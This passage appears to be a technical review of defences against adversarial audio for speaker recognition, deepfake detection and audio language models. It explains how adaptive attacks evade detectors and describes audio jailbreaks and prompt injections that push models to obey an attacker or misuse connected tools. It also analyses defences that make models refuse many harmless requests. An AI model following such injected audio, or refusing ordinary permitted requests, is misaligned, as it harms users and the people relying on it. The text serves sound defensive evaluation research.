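The test used VCTK, a collection of recordings of 110 English speakers. Wang and colleagues enrolled ten people as customers and picked ten impostors for each, which gave 100 adversarial clips per attack. The five attacks were PGD, its one-step version FGSM, Carlini and Wagner's attack, a psychoacoustic attack and a universal attack.

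The recogniser was ECAPA-TDNN, a neural network for comparing voices, set up for three tasks. Verification checks a claimed identity, closed-set identification picks one of the enrolled customers, and open-set identification can also answer that the speaker is none of them. These counts follow from the published percentages, with 500 adversarial and 300 benign clips per task:

| Task | Attacks that failed with no defence | Adversarial clips flagged | Flagged or failed anyway | Benign clips refused |
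|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | 83 | 439 | 488 | 17 |
| Closed-set identification | 117 | 431 | 500 | 17 |
| Open-set identification | 86 | 470 | 492 | 22 |

The headline accuracy of 98.7% is the average of the fourth column, which gives the share of adversarial clips that either triggered an alarm or failed to fool the recogniser. FraudWhistler flagged only 89.3% of the clips.

In this case, excluding failed attacks raises the detection rate. Of the 160 clips the detector missed, 140 had failed to fool the undefended recogniser. It flagged 1,194 of the 1,214 that succeeded, or 98.4%, so the headline detection rate is close to the rate for successful attacks.

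The 6.1% degradation is a difference in percentage points. The undefended system accepted 99.9% of benign clips and the protected one accepted 93.8%, so about one genuine attempt in 16 fails. Wang and colleagues give no AUC and no detection rate at a lower FPR. The benign clips for training and testing came from the same ten people, so the false alarm rate for a new customer could differ.

WaveGuard scored about 86% and the temporal dependency detector about 61% on the same measure as the headline figure. Both normally compare transcriptions, and Wang and colleagues don't explain how they adapted them. WaveGuard scored over 90% on FGSM, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack but below 80% on the psychoacoustic and universal attacks. FraudWhistler's scores on the five attacks were within 3.7 percentage points of each other.

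#### Playing the clips aloud

Wang and colleagues also played adversarial clips through a small loudspeaker and recorded them with smartphones in a 6-by-7-metre room. They ran 3,000 attacks, varying the distance, the background noise and the phone. FraudWhistler scored at least 97% at every distance and above 96% on every phone.

These scores again count failed attacks in the defence's favour, and playback made many more attacks fail. With background noise at 60 dB, the system with no defence already scored at least 95%, which leaves little for a detector to improve. Wang and colleagues do not report a false alarm rate for benign speech recorded in the same conditions. Noise made DistriBlock reject more benign speech, and it could do the same here.

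### The adaptive test behind the 84%

The adaptive attacker knows the recogniser, the detector's design and parameters, and even the source of its random noise. The attack tries to keep the target identity under all six types of distortion:

$$\min_\delta \; L\big(x+\delta,\, t\big) + \sum_{i=1}^{6} c_i \, L\big(d_i(x+\delta),\, t\big), \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty < \varepsilon$$

Here $L$ is the recogniser's loss for the target speaker $t$, and the $c_i$ are weights. For the four random distortions, the attack averages gradients over repeated random draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). The limit $\varepsilon$ ranged from 0.001 to 0.10. If the samples lie between −1 and 1, as is usual, this range is about 33 to 3,277 on the 16-bit scale.

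The 84% is the share of attack attempts that failed at one distortion limit, and the defence did much worse at higher limits. The attack succeeded about 75% of the time once the signal-to-noise ratio fell to roughly 15 dB, where the perturbation's average amplitude is about a sixth of the speech's.

Wang and colleagues call 84% the worst case because of a listening test. They played 60 adaptive clips to each of 31 volunteers, who judged whether each clip was benign or adversarial. As the perturbation grew, the volunteers identified more of the clips and FraudWhistler stopped fewer, and the two curves crossed at 84%. The figure is therefore

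$$\min_\varepsilon \, \max\big(A_{\text{detector}}(\varepsilon),\; A_{\text{listener}}(\varepsilon)\big)$$

where each $A$ is an accuracy on adaptive clips. The artifact appendix by Wang and colleagues states the condition openly, giving the 84% as "considering the imperceptibility to the human involved".

This worst case applies if a person hears the clip and can intervene. A bank's automated phone line has no listener, so the relevant figure there is the detector's rate of about 25% against the louder attack. If somebody is listening, 84% understates the combined detection rate, because a clip has to get past both the listener and the detector. Each misses 16% of clips at the crossing point, so only about 3% would pass both if their errors were independent.

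The listening results are also hard to interpret because all 60 clips were adversarial. A volunteer who answered "adversarial" every time would have scored 100%. Listeners in Qin and colleagues' test reported noise in 19% of untouched recordings. Without a similar control, readers can't tell how much of the 84% came from guessing.

#### A strong defence or a weak attack?

The fall from 98.7% to 84% looks moderate compared with the result for WaveGuard's quantisation, whose AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.11. Several details suggest that a better attack could lower the 84% figure further.

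The attack doesn't include the classifier in its search. It is designed to keep the target identity stable, which should bring the features closer to benign ones, but an attacker who knows the classifier could target the classifier's output directly. Wang and colleagues also don't give the number of search steps or random draws.

Two steps in the written description could have weakened the attack's search for a perturbation. The attack computes gradients directly through the compression step, although Wang and colleagues had earlier listed compression among the distortions with no differentiable version. Their pseudocode also distorts the original recording and then adds the perturbation, while the formula distorts the two together. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, the gradients left out the distortions' effect on the perturbation. This mismatch may only be an error in the write-up,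 and the released code would show which version the experiments used.

A breakdown of the 84% would also help, since it combines clips that the detector flagged with clips that never fooled the recogniser. About 19% of the fixed attacks failed with no defence. Wang and colleagues also don't report how quiet a successful attack on the undefended recogniser can be, so readers can't work out how much extra distortion FraudWhistler forces an attacker to add. Comparing the distortion needed with and without the defence gave the clearest result for both WaveGuard and the temporal dependency detector.

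### Re-tests and other attacks on speaker recognition

No outside team seems to have published a re-test of FraudWhistler, with either adaptive or non-adaptive attacks. Wang and colleagues released their code and the anonymous listening responses, which a re-test could use.

*Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* examines many of the individual distortions more thoroughly, covering 22 transformations and seven attacks. Its most effective defence combined a transformation of the recogniser's input features with adversarial training, in which the recogniser learns from attacked clips. The project page for SpeakerGuard, the test platform built for the study, offers the adaptive clips for download, labelled with settings such as a limit of 0.002 and 50 random draws per gradient.

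Other teams train a detector on adversarial clips. In *Unraveling Adversarial Examples against Speaker Identification*, Joshi, Thebaud and colleagues (2024) report a detector with an AUC of 0.982, which fell by at most 0.03 on unknown attacks. This is good evidence that the detector generalises beyond its training attacks, but an unfamiliar attack on the recogniser is still non-adaptive if it isn't designed to evade the detector.

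An impostor may not need a small perturbation. In *Scores Know Bob's Voice*, Hwang, Liu and colleagues (2026) generate a new voice and adjust it using the similarity scores the system returns, with no recording of the victim. Their attack succeeded up to 91.65% of the time with 50 queries. FraudWhistler detects finely tuned perturbations by their fragility, which a generated voice might lack, so its results don't show how well it would detect this attack.

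### Equal error rate on attacked deepfakes

Studies of deepfake detection usually report the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where the detector accepts fakes as often as it rejects genuine speech. In *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, Kayhan and Yan report two EERs for each defence, one for genuine speech against ordinary fakes and one for genuine speech against fakes that an attacker has altered to make the detector classify them as genuine.

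Their defence, DGAP, first purifies a clip lightly with a diffusion model, the kind of network that Kühne and colleagues used. If the detector's "genuine" score drops by more than a threshold, DGAP flags the clip and purifies it much more strongly before the final decision. Other clips go to the detector unchanged, because strong purification can erase the faint traces that reveal a fake.

The main white-box attacks passed only through the underlying deepfake detector and ignored the purifier, so those results are non-adaptive. In a separate test, Kayhan and Yan ran PGD through the whole defence, with the same distortion limit of 0.005. These are the EERs for the two detectors in both tests:

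| Deepfake detector | Fakes | No defence | DGAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | Unaltered | 1.17% | 1.83% |
| AASIST | PGD, fixed | 61.92% | 4.25% |
| AASIST | PGD, adaptive | 64.17% | 25.00% |
| RawGAT-ST | Unaltered | 1.25% | 1.67% |
| RawGAT-ST | PGD, fixed | 21.04% | 4.33% |
| RawGAT-ST | PGD, adaptive | 23.33% | 13.33% |

In the adaptive rows, the "no defence" column gives the EER for PGD on the bare detector. DGAP still helped against the adaptive attack, but its EER was about six times its fixed-test value on AASIST and three times on RawGAT-ST. On these detectors, it flagged 93% to 94% of the adversarial clips in the fixed test but only 33% to 34% in the adaptive test. The adaptive attack kept the score drop just below DGAP's threshold.

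The adaptive attack also relied on the BPDA shortcut, and its search was short, with 20 steps and eight random draws per step. On RawGAT-ST, PGD had needed 100 steps to fool even the undefended detector 73% of the time. Kayhan and Yan warn that a longer search might do more damage.

Each adaptive test used 120 fakes and 120 genuine clips, so misclassifying one more clip of each kind raises the EER by 0.83 percentage points. On RawGAT-ST, DGAP beat DiffPure, which purifies every clip equally, by a single clip. On AASIST, simple quantisation had an EER of 16.67%, lower than DGAP's.

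#### The threshold that moves

EER can make an attack look less harmful than it is, because the evaluator finds a new threshold after the attack. On RawGAT-ST with no defence, Carlini and Wagner's attack got 97.9% of the fakes accepted at the detector's normal threshold, yet the EER was only 20.70%. To get that EER, an operator would have to raise the threshold until the detector accepted about a fifth of the attacked fakes and rejected about a fifth of genuine speech. An operator who didn't know about the attack would leave the threshold alone and accept nearly all the attacked fakes.

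The EER also depends on whether the evaluator includes the defence. In *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026), clips from an attack adapted to simple added noise gave an EER of 41.60% with the noise and 2.40% on the recogniser alone. An attack that ignored the defence gave 69.35% on the recogniser alone. Testing the adapted clips only without the defence would have made them look almost harmless.

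The study also turns its purifiers into detectors that flag clips whose scores change too much after purification. It sets the thresholds for a chosen FPR using only clean clips, which avoids fitting them to an attack, but then tests them on fixed PGD clips. Such a detector would probably catch the clips adapted to added noise easily, because they fool the recogniser only after noise is added.

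## Defences for audio language models, 2025 and 2026

An audio language model takes in sound and text and writes or speaks a reply. It can summarise a meeting, answer a spoken question or, if a developer connects it to other software, send an email. An attack can therefore succeed without causing a transcription error. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants the model to answer a request it should refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party alters audio that somebody else will give to the model, such as a meeting recording, so that the model obeys the attacker instead of the user.

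Some defences for these models flag suspicious clips, as the detectors for speech recognisers do. Others clean the audio or push the model towards refusing. These do not score each clip, so researchers cannot compute an AUC and mostly report the attack success rate instead, which is the share of attack clips that get the unwanted response. Papers often abbreviate it as ASR, which also stands for automatic speech recognition.

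### What attack success measures

When an attacker wants one exact phrase, a program can search the reply for it, but many different replies can count as a successful jailbreak. Researchers therefore usually use another language model to judge each reply, and the judge makes mistakes. In *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) checked a judge on 120 replies to attack clips. The judge counted 88 as successful jailbreaks, while one of the researchers, who did not know which condition each reply came from, counted 99.

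Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARSteer*, found the opposite bias in a different judge. Of 500 replies, the judge labelled 226 unsafe and human raters labelled 186 unsafe. In all 43 replies that only the judge labelled unsafe, the model had refused and then discussed the topic harmlessly, for example by explaining the danger. A defence that produces many such replies would look weaker than it is.

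The attack success rate also depends on how often the model complies without an attack. Chen, Kim and colleagues tested a published jailbreak that adds a small perturbation to spoken requests. On Qwen2-Audio, the attack raised the success rate from 0.8% for plain speech to 76.7%. On LLaMA-Omni the rate was 61%, but the model had already complied with 41% of the same requests in plain speech.

A defence can lower the attack success rate without detecting attacks any better. Suppose a test has 100 attack clips and 100 ordinary requests. With no defence, the model refuses 40 of the attacks, obeys the other 60 and answers every ordinary request. One defence refuses each clip at random with a probability of one half. On average, it stops 30 of the 60 successful attacks and refuses 50 ordinary requests. Another defence uses a detector, which also stops 30 of the successful attacks but refuses only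 two ordinary requests.

| Defence | Attack success | Ordinary requests refused | Balanced refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0% | 70% |
| Coin toss | 30% | 50% | 60% |
| Detector | 30% | 2% | 84% |

Both defences halve the attack success rate, although the coin carries no information about the clip and has an AUC of 0.5. The last column is a measure that Lin and colleagues use to tell such cases apart. With $RR$ the share of requests that the model refuses,

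$$\text{BRR} = \frac{RR_{\text{harmful}} + (1 - RR_{\text{safe}})}{2}$$

This is the accuracy on a balanced test set, with a refusal counted as an alarm.

Real defences can reduce attack success while also making a model refuse many more harmless questions. Lin and colleagues tested a written instruction that tells Qwen2-Audio to refuse harmful speech. Attack success fell from 51.6% to 12.0%, but refusals of harmless questions rose from 21.6% to 63.6%, and the balanced rate fell from 70.2% to 63.2%. They had made the harmless questions by rewording the harmful ones, so that a question about forging a bank statement became one about obtaining an official statement. On a general set of audio questions, the same instruction raised refusals only from 1.2% to 2.6%, so a test using only easy benign clips would have missed the problem.

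### A detector that reads the model's attention

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) provides the clearest comparison between a fixed and an adaptive attack on these models. The researchers altered recordings so that 13 models would follow the attacker's instruction whatever the user asked. The attack had average success rates of 79% to 96% across six kinds of misbehaviour, including the misuse of connected tools.

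To detect it, they used the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input influences the next word of the reply. The attacker's audio has to win out over an instruction from the user that the attacker never sees, and it does so partly by drawing attention to itself. The detector measures the imbalance:

$$D = W_{\text{audio}} - W_{\text{context}}$$

$W_{\text{audio}}$ contains the attention weights on the recording, and $W_{\text{context}}$ contains those on the user's instruction. Both have separate entries for each part of the network that computes attention. The detector compresses the differences into a few numbers, and a linear classifier then uses these to separate benign clips from adversarial ones.

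For the adaptive test, the attacker knew about the detector and pulled less strongly on the model's attention:

| Attack | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Aware of the detector | 0.90 | 0.69 |

Recall is the same as the true positive rate, so the share of attacks the detector missed rose from 7% to 31%. Precision, which depends on the mix of clips, fell much less.

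Chen, Wang and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a stronger pull on attention makes the attack work more often but also makes it easier to detect. In their test, weakening the pull favoured the attacker, whose success rate fell by at most 10 percentage points. If an attack's success rate fell from 90% to 80%, and success and detection were independent, the share of attempts that succeed undetected would rise from about 6% to 25%.

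Another experiment in the study suggests why the attacker gave up so little. On one model, attacks prepared for many different user instructions succeeded more than 77% of the time without deliberately drawing the model's attention to the adversarial audio. Doing so raised the success rate by only 1 to 14 percentage points. Attention still shifted towards the adversarial audio without this step, which may be why the detector still had a recall of 0.69.

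The two precision figures suggest different false positive rates. For a fixed mix of clips, the false positive rate is proportional to $\text{recall} \times (1/\text{precision} - 1)$, which on a balanced set gives 1.9% for the original test and 7.7% for the adaptive one. Adapting the attack can't change how often a fixed detector flags the same benign clips, so either the mix of clips or the benign clips changed, or the researchers refitted the classifier. If they refitted it to the adaptive clips, a detector that had seen only the original attack might do worse than 0.69.

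A stronger adaptive attack may also exist. This one tried only one setting for reducing its pull on attention, and it didn't search for clips the classifier would label benign. The 0.69 is therefore an upper bound on the recall the detector would keep against a determined attacker.

#### Other detectors on the same attack

Chen, Wang and colleagues also tested three detectors that don't use attention, but only on the original attack. In the first, the model checked whether its own reply matched the user's request. This caught 28% of attacks with a 4% false positive rate, but almost none of those that made the model refuse or claim not to hear the audio, because such replies don't look malicious.

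The second defence hid part of the audio from the model and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed, on the theory that adversarial clips are fragile. The defence's AUC was between 0.71 and 0.85, depending on how much audio it hid. Its equal error rate was 21% to 36%, far too high for a voice assistant.

The third defence, WaveGuard, had an AUC below 0.6 for all four transformations tested. One of these, LPC, did well in Hussain and colleagues' tests, but the results aren't directly comparable. A language model can word the same answer in many ways, so Chen, Wang and colleagues replaced the character error rate with a difference in output probabilities. They suspect this signal is unstable. The attack also disguises its perturbation as natural echo, which the transformations may not remove. Chen, Wang and colleagues did not test mel inversion, WaveGuard's recommended transformation.

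A detector may also score highly because it has learned to recognise the traces of one particular attack. Chen, Kim and colleagues trained a detector on the internal activations of Qwen2-Audio and found that an ordinary classifier working on the input audio did equally well. They warn that the activation detector recognises the family of perturbations, not necessarily a successful jailbreak. When they remade the perturbations for 20 requests, from three random starting points each, the perturbations for every request had their largest share of energy in the same frequency band. An attacker who avoided that pattern could be much harder to detect, but the study didn't test this.

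### SARSteer and two meanings of "adaptive"

SARSteer, which Lin and colleagues first released in October 2025, steers a model towards refusal without deciding whether a clip is an attack. It works in three steps:

1. Run 100 harmful spoken questions through the model twice, once as they are and once with a refusal such as "I cannot assist with that" added as text. The average difference in the model's internal activations gives a refusal direction $v$ for each layer.
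2. Run 100 harmless questions through the model and find the ten directions $U$ in which their activations vary most. Remove these from $v$, so that steering interferes less with ordinary requests: $v_\perp = (I - UU^\top)\,v$.
3. When the model is in use, add a small multiple of what remains to the activations for every request: $h' = h + 0.1\,v_\perp$.

Lin and colleagues tested the defence under a heading that describes the attacks as adaptive. They used two well-known text jailbreaks: PAIR, which rewords a harmful request, and GCG, which appends an optimised string of characters. They converted the attack text to speech and played 50 samples of each to the model Kimi-Audio. With the defence, attack success fell from 58% to 10% for PAIR and from 14% to 6% for GCG.

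Neither attack was adapted to SARSteer. Lin and colleagues describe no step in which an attack used the steering direction or learned from the defended model's replies. They call the attacks "audio-adapted", which is accurate because the attacks were changed from text to speech. In jailbreak research, "adaptive" can also describe an attack that revises its wording in response to a model's replies. Such an attack is still non-adaptive with respect to a defence if the attacker never runs it against that defence while preparing it.

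The difference matters because readers take an adaptive result as an estimate of the worst case. The 10% shows how SARSteer handles attacks not designed to defeat it, so it is comparable to WaveGuard's results on fixed clips, not those under adaptive attack. SARSteer adds the same vector for every request, and its code is public, so an attacker with the model's parameters could search for clips that work on the steered model. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

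The samples are also small. For PAIR, the number of successful attacks fell from 29 to 5 out of 50. That drop is too large to be chance, but the 95% interval for the remaining success rate runs from about 3% to 22%. For GCG, the number fell from 7 to 3, which could be due to chance. Even in the best case, where SARSteer stopped four attacks and let no new ones through, an exact two-sided test gives p = 0.125.

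GCG also barely counts as an attack here. Kimi-Audio complied with 15.6% of the harmful questions in plain speech, so the 14% for GCG is no improvement. Lin and colleagues explain that converting the text to speech distorts the optimised string. The same thing happened when they altered the waveform directly on Qwen2-Audio:

| Audio given to Qwen2-Audio | No defence | SARSteer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful speech | 51.6% | 10.8% |
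| With random noise | 27.2% | 7.2% |
| With a PGD perturbation | 24.4% | 6.0% |

The perturbation succeeded less often than random noise, and about half as often as unmodified speech. Lin and colleagues suggest that both the perturbation and the noise made the speech harder to understand. PAIR was the only one of these attacks that succeeded more often than unmodified speech, so only its results are evidence of how well SARSteer defends against an effective attack. The perturbation that Chen, Kim and colleagues studied would have been a harder test. It raised the success rate on the same model from 0.8% to 76.7%, though with twice the peak limit and a different set of requests.

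### Refusals of harmless requests

A comparison in September 2026 gives a less favourable picture of SARSteer. Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, tested their own defence and several earlier ones on Qwen2-Audio, using three collections of jailbreaks. Between them, the collections cover altered waveforms, disguised wording, several languages and requests spread over conversations with more than one speaker. For benign speech, they used recordings of questions that sound dangerous but aren't. The first three columns show the share of unsafe replies, and the last shows the change in refusals of benign questions, in percentage points:

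| Defence | AJailBench | JALMBench | SACRED-Bench | Benign refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 16.7% | 42.5% | – |
| SARSteer | 4.4% | 6.1% | 26.9% | +41.6 |
| ALMGuard | 13.1% | 22.7% | 43.6% | +12.0 |
| Transcribing first | 12.2% | 31.1% | 3.2% | +1.4 |
| AEGIS | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% | +5.3 |

Qwen2-Audio already refused 36.8% of the benign questions with no defence, and 78.4% with SARSteer. Lin and colleagues had reported benign refusal rates of at most 1.6% on three newer models. Their main result for Qwen2-Audio is a balanced rate of 79.95%, which is compatible with any benign refusal rate from zero to 40%.

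The two teams used different benign questions, and Liao and colleagues fitted SARSteer to their own training data, so the gap doesn't prove that either result is wrong. Both teams also counted refusals by searching replies for set phrases. Lin and colleagues' list includes "avoid" and "It's important to note", which may appear in a helpful answer.

Ranking the defences on any single collection of attacks would have been unreliable. Transcribing the audio with Whisper before passing it on nearly eliminated unsafe replies on SACRED-Bench but almost doubled them on JALMBench. ALMGuard, which adds a protective perturbation to incoming audio, made the model refuse more benign questions without reducing unsafe replies on any of the three attack collections.

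AEGIS combines detection with steering. A small network reads the activations halfway through the model and estimates the risk of the request. If the estimate passes a threshold, extra components in the later layers push the model towards refusal, with increasing strength until it refuses. Liao and colleagues also tested a version without the risk estimate, which intervened on every request. Its unsafe rates were between 0.3% and 2.2%, close to those of the full system, but it raised benign refusals by 21.9 points, compared with 5.3 for the full system. Almost all the benefit of detection here was the smaller rise in benign refusals, which the attack success rate does not measure.

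The table shows results for AEGIS on collections it had not trained on, which is a better test than using familiar attacks. Across six models and all three collections, the average unsafe rate fell from 17.9% to 2.6% in this test, and to 0.4% when training included examples from the same collection. Liao and colleagues call the increase in benign refusals marginal. It averaged 6.3 points in the version trained on familiar attacks, but on Voxtral Small refusals rose from 3.2% to 10.9%. They give no separate error rates for the risk estimate and acknowledge that they didn't test attacks adapted to AEGIS.

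Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, tested attacks and defences on ten open models and reported attack success, refusals of harmless requests, and delay. They conclude that current defences make models more robust but worse in ordinary use. They also found serious weaknesses using an attack that tries many altered versions of a spoken request and needs only one to work. If each version had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of 50 would succeed 92% of the time. A low success rate for single attempts therefore offers limited protection against an attacker who can keep trying.

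### Processing the audio before the model hears it

Simple audio processing can stop an attack that ignores it. In July 2025, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, made a noise that caused Qwen2-Audio to respond as though somebody had said "Hey Qwen". It worked every time, both as a file and after they had played it from a laptop and recorded it on a phone. They then processed the audio in three ways that the attack had not prepared for:

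| Processing | Success, original file | Success, phone recording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Sample rate changed by 20% | 100% | 0% |
| Noise reduction, full strength | 70% | 0% |
| Noise reduction, 75% strength | 100% | 100% |
| EnCodec, 1.5 to 12 kbps | 0% | 0% |
| EnCodec, 24 kbps | 50% | 0% |

The attack was much more fragile in the phone recording than in the file, perhaps because transmission through the air had already removed most of its margin. EnCodec, the neural codec that Prescott and colleagues also tested, was the most effective defence, and noise reduction worked only at full strength.

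These percentages are weak evidence of how often the processing would stop other attacks. Sadasivan and colleagues used the noise they had made for one target phrase and sampled the model's reply ten times, so 0% means that a single attack failed all ten times. They also didn't measure how the processing affects ordinary requests. If it makes the model misunderstand a request, the user is no better off than if the model had refused it.

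Sadasivan and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows about the processing could prepare for it. Their own attack had already overcome a similar obstacle. The first version never worked through the air, but it worked every time on the phone recording once they included time shifts, background noise and missing frequencies in the search. They deliberately tested defences that this search left out. Even EnCodec's good result here may depend on the attack, as it did in Prescott and colleagues' tests.
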